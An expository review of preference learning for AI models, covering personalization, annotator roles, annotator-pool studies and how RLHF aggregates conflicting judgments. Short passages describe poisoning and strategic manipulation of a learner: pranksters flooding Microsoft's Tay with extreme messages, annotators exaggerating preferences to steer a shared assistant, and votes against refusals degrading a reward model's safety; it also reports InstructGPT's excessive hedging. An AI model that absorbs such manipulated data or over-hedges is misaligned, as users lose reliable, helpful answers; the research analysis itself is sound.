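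Even a perfectly loyal assistant will meet situations in which its user has never shown a preference. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. Most people value not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but few have ever had to show it. An assistant could correctly interpret every choice a person had ever made and still have no evidence of how they feel about scorpions. The problem grows as the assistant becomes more capable, because it can bring about more kinds of outcomes.

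Data about other people solve part of the problem. Spotify can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from the tastes of other listeners. Russell imagines household robots in Berkeley that learn that many Green Party members are vegetarian and adjust their expectations when they enter another Green household. They can reverse the adjustment if that household turns out to like whale meat. But de Font-Reaulx argues that such statistics will not be enough for highly personal situations or for unprecedented events, such as a new type of catastrophe.

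The proposed solution is to reason from some of a person's values to others. People want many things because they expect those things to lead to something else they want. Nobody needs to watch Emmanuel Macron's cousin react to a scorpion, because the cousin presumably values health and would see a scorpion as a threat to it. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over other outcomes x

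Here r(o) is what o is worth to the person for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference the person expects o to make through x. Suppose having the flu is 100 points worse for Miriam than not having it, and she believes vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Vaccination is then worth 12 points to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed it made no difference to her risk, it would be worth nothing.

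The formula also shows how people with the same basic values can disagree about caveats. Suppose that everyone loses one point by spending time reading a caveat and 100 points by making a mistake. If one caveat in a thousand prevents an expert from making a mistake, she gains an average of 0.1 points per caveat, which is less than she loses by reading it. If one in twenty prevents a beginner from making a mistake, he gains an average of 5 points per caveat. The expert should therefore prefer an answer without caveats, while the beginner should prefer one with them. An assistant that learned only that the expert dislikes caveats would wrongly predict that the beginner does too, but it could predict his preference correctly if it learned why she dislikes them.

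However, her choices may not reveal why she prefers plain answers. She might have no use for the information, or she might dislike hedging, which would make r(o) negative. Both explanations fit her choosing the plain answer 19 times out of 20. The assistant could ask her, or see what she chooses in a field she doesn't know.

How much an assistant can learn about one person's values from another's therefore depends on what the two people share. The neuroscience that de Font-Reaulx cites supports the idea that people share a way of valuing things, by computing expected value, but it does not show that they value the same things. The guess about Macron's cousin is safe because almost everyone wants to stay healthy, and that knowledge comes from many people, not from one. This kind of inference is strongest for preferences that serve basic needs and weakest for tastes with no further reason behind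 them, such as a liking for a dry tone. For those tastes, the assistant has only the shrinkage calculation, which put 99% of the weight on the blunt user's record when predicting her and 20% when estimating the average.

### The case for learning individual preferences

Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences, not aggregated ones. Developers train models on the judgments of a few thousand people and deploy them to billions, and the average they aim for may suit no one well. Gârbacea draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea accepts that the theorem does not transfer directly to RLHF, but concludes from it that every way of combining preferences involves a choice of values. Personalized models also outperform others by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark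 for personalized text generation.

The paper describes personalization as a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with unusual tastes gain and nobody loses. That holds only if the system estimates individual tastes well. Critics object that preferences shift with mood and framing, so a system that follows them may amplify noise. Gârbacea answers that some preferences, including communication style, are fairly stable, and that better models can separate these from passing ones. But even a stable taste can be hard to measure from only a few conversations per person, as in PRISM. For a new user, the best estimate is mostly the average of other people's preferences, so a system that learns individual preferences still needs pooled data. Some of the methods Gârbacea surveys combine the two by splitting the reward into a universal part and a personal part.

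Another objection is that current assistants already serve hundreds of millions of people well enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen the alternative, and that average satisfaction can be high even when a minority is served badly. Both points are fair, but neither shows how much a typical user would gain.

The objection about manipulation is harder to answer. A model that knows someone's values and vulnerabilities can tailor its persuasion to them. Gârbacea replies that pushing everyone towards majority preferences is also manipulation, and cites a study in which nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of language models. That is a real drawback of uniformity, but a uniform push doesn't exploit any one person's weaknesses. Gârbacea also calls for safeguards and for user control over what the system has learned about them.

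Finally, if every user's assistant behaves differently, auditors and regulators have no common behaviour to check. Gârbacea proposes personalizing what mainly affects the user, such as tone and length, while keeping facts, safety and the treatment of third parties the same for everyone. This gives up the premise that an assistant owes others only the consideration its user would give them. The letter to the customer remains a hard case, because its tone would be personalized to the user even though the customer has to read it.

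Giving each user a separate adapter or profile can address the objection that users share one model, but somebody's judgments must still determine the part common to all users and the default behaviour for new ones.

### What annotators are for

Whose judgments a developer should use depends on why it consults annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

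In the extension model, annotators stand in for the developer and apply its views to more cases than its own staff have time for. OpenAI's researchers wrote of their work on InstructGPT, an early assistant, that "we are aligning to our preferences". They chose annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%. On this model, the pool of annotators doesn't need to be representative, and three would be enough if they reliably reproduced the developer's judgments. An annotator's quirk is an error only because it departs from the developer's taste, so the developer's own quirks don't count as errors.

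In the evidence model, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't know. If the developer wants to learn a community's preferences, such as which words people find offensive, the pool of annotators should normally resemble that community, because a skewed pool gives a biased estimate. A small pool also makes the estimate less precise. The developer should keep the percentages instead of a majority verdict, because the spread of opinion is part of what it wants to learn.

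If the developer wants to know a fact, such as whether an answer could harm someone, asking a variety of people matters more than matching the population's proportions, since members of a group may notice harms that outsiders overlook. A random pool of 40 people has a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A developer who relies only on random sampling could therefore miss a harm that only this group would recognize.

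In the authority model, annotators act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and their verdicts bind the developer because of who they are. A single annotator lacks this authority. Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound. An unrepresentative pool lacks this authority even if its answers match those of a representative one, whereas in the evidence model the matching answers would be enough.

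Developers often mix these roles without meaning to. InstructGPT's annotators were told to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". They could have read this as a request to apply company policy, their own opinions or the community's standards. When annotators compare answers under such instructions, some apparent differences in taste may be differences in how they understood the job.

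A developer can also select annotators who agree with its staff and present the results as the public's values. Coyne calls this misattribution, and warns that it can make the developer seem to have handed over responsibility that it still holds. Better statistics would not correct the mistake, because it lies in how the developer describes whose preferences it collected.

Coyne recommends choosing the role to fit the question. Questions about medication doses call for evidence about facts, and questions about offensiveness call for evidence about preferences. Whether an assistant should take a stance on a political controversy is a question for the authority role. Tone mostly falls under extension, because there is no correct answer and a company may decide how its product sounds. Gârbacea would let the user choose the tone. The two views are compatible if the developer sets a default that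 users can change. However, caveats are not only a matter of tone, because some of them are safety information.

### Several principals with different interests

When people's judgments decide how a shared assistant behaves, some of those people have a reason to exaggerate. Researchers study this with assistance games. In the basic version, a robot's only objective is to get a person what they want, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. So the person has every reason to teach the robot honestly.

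Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend this to one robot serving N people with different payoffs. Each person first demonstrates what they like, and the robot then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. This sum weights everyone equally, an approach the economist John Harsanyi defended, except that he would ignore the preferences of people who want others to suffer. Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that comparing one person's payoff with another's remains an open problem.

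People may benefit from misrepresenting their preferences, since each cares about their own outcome and not the total. Suppose two colleagues share an assistant that averages the number of caveats in their sample reports. One wants four caveats and the other wants six, so honest samples give an average of five. If the first colleague submits a sample with only two, the average falls to four, which is what she wants. The assistant now has evidence of a much stronger taste for bluntness than she has. More samples from her would not correct this, because the error isn't random.

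A theorem by Allan Gibbard shows how general the problem is. If a procedure gives everyone a strategy, honest or not, that is best whatever the others do, it must either let one person choose the outcome or allow only two possible outcomes. Procedures that use chance and meet the same condition can only pick at random among procedures of these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues applied the theorem to learning from demonstrations and showed that a computer can quickly work out the most effective exaggeration. In an earlier version of the work, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people teaching a robot on a grid of 30 squares. One of them did best by being honest when their interests overlapped, and by misleading the robot when the other person wanted something different.

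One real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist comments by sending it large numbers of extreme messages.

The proposed way around Gibbard's theorem is to learn from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. Let β measure how much a person cares about the direct result of their own demonstration compared with the robot's later behaviour. If payoffs are whole numbers no larger than M, honesty is always best when β is greater than M. For a single choice, this is because a person who picks dishonestly loses at least β and gains at most M. Smaller values of β can also reduce the incentive to be dishonest. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter reason to act strategically falls from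 1/3 to 1/9 when β rises from 0 to 1. In the grid simulation, however, β had to exceed about 100 before the strategic person had an incentive to be honest.

By this reasoning, a user's choice of which draft to send is better evidence than a click on a thumbs-down button, because the user gives up nothing by clicking. But one user among millions can rarely expect to change a shared model, so deliberate exaggeration is more likely in a small team or an organized campaign.

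Honest choices can also fail to reveal a good compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each picks a favourite worth 0.6 to the two of them combined, while the middle option, which neither picks, is worth 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people act in turn and rewarding each person only the first time they choose a given option, which encourages them to reveal their second and third choices. Their method still takes the group of people as given. If the group is all engineers, the robot maximizes the total value to those engineers, even if that harms everyone else.

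## What studies of annotator pools have found

A developer that trains one assistant for everyone learns what people want from the few annotators it recruits. How much those annotators' quirks affect the assistant depends on how evenly they share the work and how much they differ from one another and from the assistant's users.

### Two pools from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

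A contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person rank each set. The researchers found that comparisons from the same ranking were so closely related that a reward model overfitted when they trained it on them as separate examples. They solved this by training on each ranking as a single unit. However, rankings by the same contractor are also related, and this fix doesn't address that. If the contractors had divided the roughly 33,000 training prompts equally, each would have produced more than 800 rankings.

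Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data. The researchers kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On about 320 comparisons, the researchers' choices matched the crowdworkers' about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

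When n people contribute equally, the differences between them leave an error variance of τ²/n in the estimated average, as in the earlier formula. When they contribute unequally, as in a pool like this, the error variance is τ² times the sum of their squared shares of the data. If 20 people supply 4% of the data each, that sum is at least 20 × 0.04² = 0.032, about the same as for 31 equal contributors. Adding thousands of occasional contributors could not raise the equivalent number of equal contributors above about 31, and it would be lower if the 20 split their 80% of the data unevenly.

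For a taste that shows up in every conversation, 31 people are a reasonable sample. If a developer picked them at random, their average would typically differ from the average of the population they came from by about 0.18 of a standard deviation of individual tastes. But Anthropic's workers were not a random sample of the public. Most came from the American workforce of Amazon's Mechanical Turk and held a special qualification on that site. The average is also less reliable on narrow subjects. Crowdworkers chose what to talk about, so one or two people could have supplied most of the comparisons on, say, contract law. If they liked caveats, that preference would shape how the model discusses contracts.

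### Testing on people outside the pool

A reward model that has learned its annotators' quirks should predict their choices better than it predicts other people's. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing their annotators into five groups, then training a reward model on four groups and testing it on the fifth, leaving out each group once. The models predicted 72.4% of choices correctly for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for the others. This small drop of 2.8 percentage points is some of the best evidence that a pool's quirks need not do much damage.

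But all five groups came from the same team, whose members had all passed the same screening, including a test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers. This test could not detect a taste shared by the whole team, because it would carry over from four groups to the fifth. A second test partly addresses that problem. OpenAI hired more people from the same suppliers without screening them, and used none of their judgments in training. These new annotators preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, compared with 73%), so the screening does not seem to have produced an unusually uniform team. But the choice between the two models was fairly easy, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked, and people who disagree about caveats can still agree that an answer should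 address the question.

The five-group test is also weak evidence of how much individuals differ. Suppose the reward model learns the average taste of 32 people, four-fifths of the pool. If τ² is the variance in taste between people, the mean squared distance from that average is τ² × 31/32 for one of the 32 and τ² × 33/32 for a new person from the same population, about 6% more. The model should therefore predict both almost equally well, even if people's tastes differ greatly. The result supports averaging over 32 people, but it doesn't show that any one person's preferences would predict the others'. To test that, researchers would have to train a reward model on one annotator at a time.

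Models can generalize much worse when a few people produce most of a small dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of sentences or questions that paid workers had written for language models to classify or answer. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, tested it on examples by workers whose writing it had not seen, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size.

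On OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,500 science questions written by 84 workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five groups of new workers. One worker had written 24% of the questions, and BERT could identify that person's work fairly reliably from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, with 132 workers, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 6.5 points to a loss of 9.5. On MNLI, with 380 workers and about 400,000 examples, the largest loss was under 5 points.

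Geva and colleagues checked whether new workers had written harder questions by moving between 10% and 30% of a productive worker's examples into the training data, while keeping its total size the same. Accuracy on the rest of that worker's questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions were not inherently too hard for BERT. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI. The researchers suggest that the dataset's size and more even division of labour made the model less dependent on particular workers.

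These losses are a poor guide to the size of the effect in preference data, because the workers wrote the examples and did not judge answers. A model can exploit a worker's writing habits, such as making the correct option longer than the wrong ones, and someone who only chooses between two answers reveals fewer such habits. However, Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts as well as judging the answers, so a reward model could learn to associate one worker's way of asking with that worker's tastes, even without being given the worker's name. A user who wrote in a similar way would then get answers suited to that worker.

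### Training models on different groups of people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested the effect of the annotator pool more directly by training the same models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety filtering. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-answer pairs.

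Raters disagreed about how to score an answer in about 85% of cases. Some of the differences were associated with raters' gender, race or politics. In an analysis that adjusted for other traits, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

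The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train seven language models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each of the groups they were comparing. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than models trained on men's.

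Changing who gives the ratings changes the model, but not by much. The gaps may well be smaller on everyday requests, since people's gender and politics probably matter more when they judge offensive remarks about women than when they judge a recipe. The gaps also did not carry over from one quality to the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness from models trained on men's.

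Each of these figures compares the averages of two large groups, where individual quirks mostly cancel out, so they don't limit how much effect one unusual person could have. People within a group disagreed widely. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.38 among both women and men, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A developer who balanced a pool by gender and politics would still face most of the disagreement.

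The same researchers also compared five ways of combining the toxicity ratings. The table shows how each model's toxicity changed from before training, so a more negative number means a less toxic model.

| Method | What the model trained on | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rater's score for every item | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean score for each item | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The majority's score | −0.158 |
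| One rater | The first rater's score for each item | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But keeping all the ratings gave the models about three times as many training examples as taking one rater's score per item. Requiring full consensus left far fewer examples, because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of items. The fairest comparison is between averaging the ratings and using a single rater, because both methods supply one score per item. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.083 (about 8 percentage points) more than using a single rater, which is more than twice the gap between models trained on men's and women's ratings. Averaging also did nearly as well as keeping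 every rating, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on preserving the disagreement.

This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's practice of having one person judge most comparisons. However, averaging three scores reduces the effects of both carelessness and individual quirks, and the experiment can't show which mattered more. No one person dominated the single-rater data, either. Nobody rated more than five items, so the 1,761 scores must have come from at least 353 people. A low toxicity score also doesn't prove that a model matches what the raters wanted, because they might have accepted a ruder model.

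### Taste, noise and instructions

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, a rate that two very different pools could produce. In one, everyone has the same taste but picks the answer they like less 16% of the time, through carelessness or doubt, so two people agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases. In the other, nobody makes mistakes, but on each comparison 16% of people firmly prefer the less popular answer, which gives the same rate of agreement.

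Asking each annotator the same question twice would tell these pools apart, because people in the careless pool would contradict themselves 27% of the time and people in the other never would. Collecting more judgments per comparison would correct for the errors in the careless pool and reveal its shared taste, but in the other pool it would only confirm that a minority disagrees.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated judgments in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One participant saw a model answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help on three occasions, and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100. An assistant could probably learn little about that person's preferences from these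 scores.

The researchers distinguish four things a rating may reflect. A person may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. They may form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. One participant rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, scoring it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A rating may also be a mistake or a result of misunderstanding the task. Finally, it may express a real preference, which should stay stable under repetition and rewording.

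Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a person had given conflicting scores to the same exchange. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, four a mistake and one a real but unsettled preference. These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most preference data is meaningless. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

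Removing unreliable annotators to reduce noise can also change whose views count. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

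If lenient annotators are lenient because they don't read carefully, removing them brings the data closer to what people think. But people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may partly select for strictness. A developer who kept only the consistent annotators could mistake the preferences of a strict minority for those of the public. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would produce better reward models. They also found no background or personality trait that predicted inconsistency well enough for a developer to screen for it in advance.

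Repeating questions would not reveal that two annotators understand the task differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive, and each could still answer consistently. A developer who personalized the assistant in response to their disagreement would be mistaking the effect of a badly worded question for a difference in the two people's preferences.

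Instructions can also make annotators' judgments more alike without reflecting any annotator's own taste. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to reward humility about what a model can know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The blunt user would find this answer exasperating, and many of the annotators might too. Giving the same instruction to 40,000 annotators instead of 40 would probably not have removed the hedging.

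OpenAI also changed its instructions during the project, asking annotators to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore make opposite choices at the two stages without any change in preference. Working conditions might have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction, but they present only a plan for testing this, with no results yet.

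### Datasets with conflicting preferences

If annotators in different pools were all expressing general human values, their preferences should be similar. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) checked this in seven public datasets. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognizable features, such as using emojis or refusing a request. It estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length. With about four features per comparison, the method captured two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

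Several preferences reversed between datasets. Jokes and informal language helped an answer on Reddit, but annotators in PRISM and in Anthropic's 2022 data disliked them. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 points.

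The blunt user's taste would also look normal in some datasets and unusual in others. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points in Anthropic's data, and definite, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit. But in PRISM, answers that asserted a definite opinion lost 8 points. A developer with only one of these datasets could confidently draw a conclusion about what people want that another dataset would contradict.

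These reversals do not prove that the pools contain people with different tastes, because the same person might enjoy a joke on Reddit and dislike one from an assistant. PRISM's organizers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a firm opinion from a machine is more likely to annoy people. In Community Alignment, another preference dataset, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could easily learn from this that people dislike environmental advice, and give it lower scores even when someone asks for it.

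To find stable differences between people, the researchers needed many judgments from each annotator within one dataset. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, so the researchers could estimate each feature's average effect and how much it varied between people, much as the earlier formula splits a preference into μ and u_i. Annotators differed most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists, with a standard deviation between people of 0.42, compared with no more than 0.22 for any other feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

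A developer who used one random annotator to guess whether most people prefer lists would be right about 82% of the time. Adjusting for individual taste also helped little. After learning from 16 of a person's conversations, a model that took account of that person's view of paragraphs predicted their other choices at most 1.1% better on a standard measure of accuracy. This supports the view that quirks often make little difference to a typical comparison.

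However, a dataset can reveal a preference for some quality only if its answers differ in that quality. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied in tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment's organizers asked one model for answers reflecting diverse values, and those answers varied more in content than in style. If two answers are equally blunt, people's choices between them can't show whether they like bluntness, no matter how many people choose. Similarity between the answers may therefore be part of the reason a study finds only small differences between people.

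A preference that affects few comparisons can still have a large effect on a reward model where it applies. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena's data and tested whether it could pick the safe answer out of four. It succeeded 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, because visitors had often voted against refusals. The researchers reversed the 1,000 votes in which this pattern was strongest and retrained the model. Its success rate rose to 46.2%. Its average accuracy on other tests, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the change.

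## Why adding more annotators is not enough

Hiring 40,000 annotators instead of 40 would reduce the error that comes from sampling only a few people. But it can't reveal a preference for an answer that no annotator saw, and it doesn't help if training combines everyone's choices into one score that doesn't show how much each person cared.

### Choosing from a narrow menu

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a religious annotator is shown four answers and all of them are secular, the annotator still has to pick one, and the developer records another preference for a secular answer.

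*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied how narrow these menus are. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four short answers to each. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. For these sets, the researchers hand-picked an answer for each end of the dimension and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

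Participants' values varied widely within each country but hardly at all between countries. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. 59% of participants were closer to traditional or survival values than every model on at least one dimension.

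The 41% excludes every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, so it does not measure how many people like what models normally write. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked answers, which gave that side two options out of four.

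Developers usually produce the answers that annotators choose from by sampling one or more models independently. On the everyday prompts, a set of four such answers included one reflecting traditional values 15% of the time and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time, averaged across models. Increasing the randomness of the sampling did not reliably help. When a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four of GPT-4o's answers began "Of course!" Asking each model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%. With this method, one of GPT-4o's answers to the procrastinating user suggested spending five minutes on the task instead.

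To test the effect on training, the researchers paired about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM with three different menus. GPT-4o stood in for the annotator, picking the answer that best fitted a target value. The researchers trained Llama models on those choices, then used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained model fitted the target better than the original did. A result of 50% means no change. The table gives the results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO.

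| Target value | Four ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Four deliberately diverse answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Sampling from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for variety. If four answers fit the target equally well, the choice among them is arbitrary, and the model learns nothing about the target from it.

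GPT-4o was in effect a single annotator with one fixed taste, so this failure can occur without any disagreement between people. A million annotators with that taste would have made much the same choices. Adding new prompts would help because each might produce a traditional answer, but if only 15% do, most of the annotators' work provides no information about that preference.

The diverse menus did not always do better. When the researchers put ten examples of survival-minded choices in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it, the result was 43% with diverse answers and 49% with PRISM's originals. In the reinforcement-learning runs, they often used a stronger penalty with the ordinary menus to stop models from collapsing into refusals, so those runs often differed in more than the menus. GPT-4o did both the choosing and the judging, and no people rated the trained models. Zhang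 and colleagues acknowledge that they showed a benefit only for these two dimensions.

They used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, the dataset in which annotators differed most over paragraphs and bulleted lists. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose the menu of answers is good and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. Answer A leaves out a warning and answer B includes it. For 60% of people, A is better by 1 unit. The other 40% need the warning, and for them B is better by 5 units. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the fitted Bradley-Terry score favours A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But on average B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

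More annotators would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. A 95% confidence interval for A's share of wins runs from about 50% to 70% after 100 comparisons, and from 59.9% to 60.1% after a million. If B were better for the minority by only 0.1 units, A would be the better answer on average, but each comparison would still have the same result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that when the data do not identify annotators, the data affect the outcome of RLHF only through how often each answer wins for each prompt.

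Real people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and how often they do this gives a little information about how much they care. If everyone in the example followed the Bradley-Terry formula with their own scores, the majority would pick A 73% of the time and the minority would pick B more than 99% of the time. A would then win 44% of comparisons, and the fitted score would correctly favour B, but only by 0.24. If the minority's stake were 50 units instead of 5, B's lead would grow only to 0.25, because people who already choose B almost every time can't choose it much more often.

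Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when hidden context, such as the annotator's identity, affects the choices, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited data and every pair compared equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives, and is named after a voting rule that produces the same ranking. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. But the researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. The two rankings differ for their college-admissions chatbot, for example, because the few students who need to hear about the Pell Grant need it badly.

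Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a developer might reasonably let the majority decide an assistant's tone. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the target should be the average, one subgroup's preferences, each person's own or some more robust combination. But a developer who reads the fitted score as average benefit can mistake an average harm for a benefit, or the reverse.

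With three or more answers, the Borda count can favour one that few people want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common kinds of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones only 1. But if readers choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so training ranks them first.

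A compromise can be the right choice, though. If the first two kinds of reader valued medium summaries at 3, medium would be best, with an average of 2.33. Readers who always picked the summary they preferred would make the same choices in both cases, so the developer could not tell which case applied.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. In a similar test with text, one simulated annotator liked short sentences and the other liked long ones, and the trained model wrote far more medium-length sentences than either wanted. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers' tastes without knowing who had made each choice, but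 the same approach failed on the sentences.

Changing how often annotators see one answer can also reverse the ranking of two others. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the population values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers that annotators see, DPO ranks the second answer above the first. If it makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first above the second, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences. The researchers found similar reversals when they estimated preferences from Pew Research Center surveys, including one that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. Because the score depends partly on how the developer sampled the answers, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* denies that pooled comparisons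 recover a neutral "human preference".

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean score m and a standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

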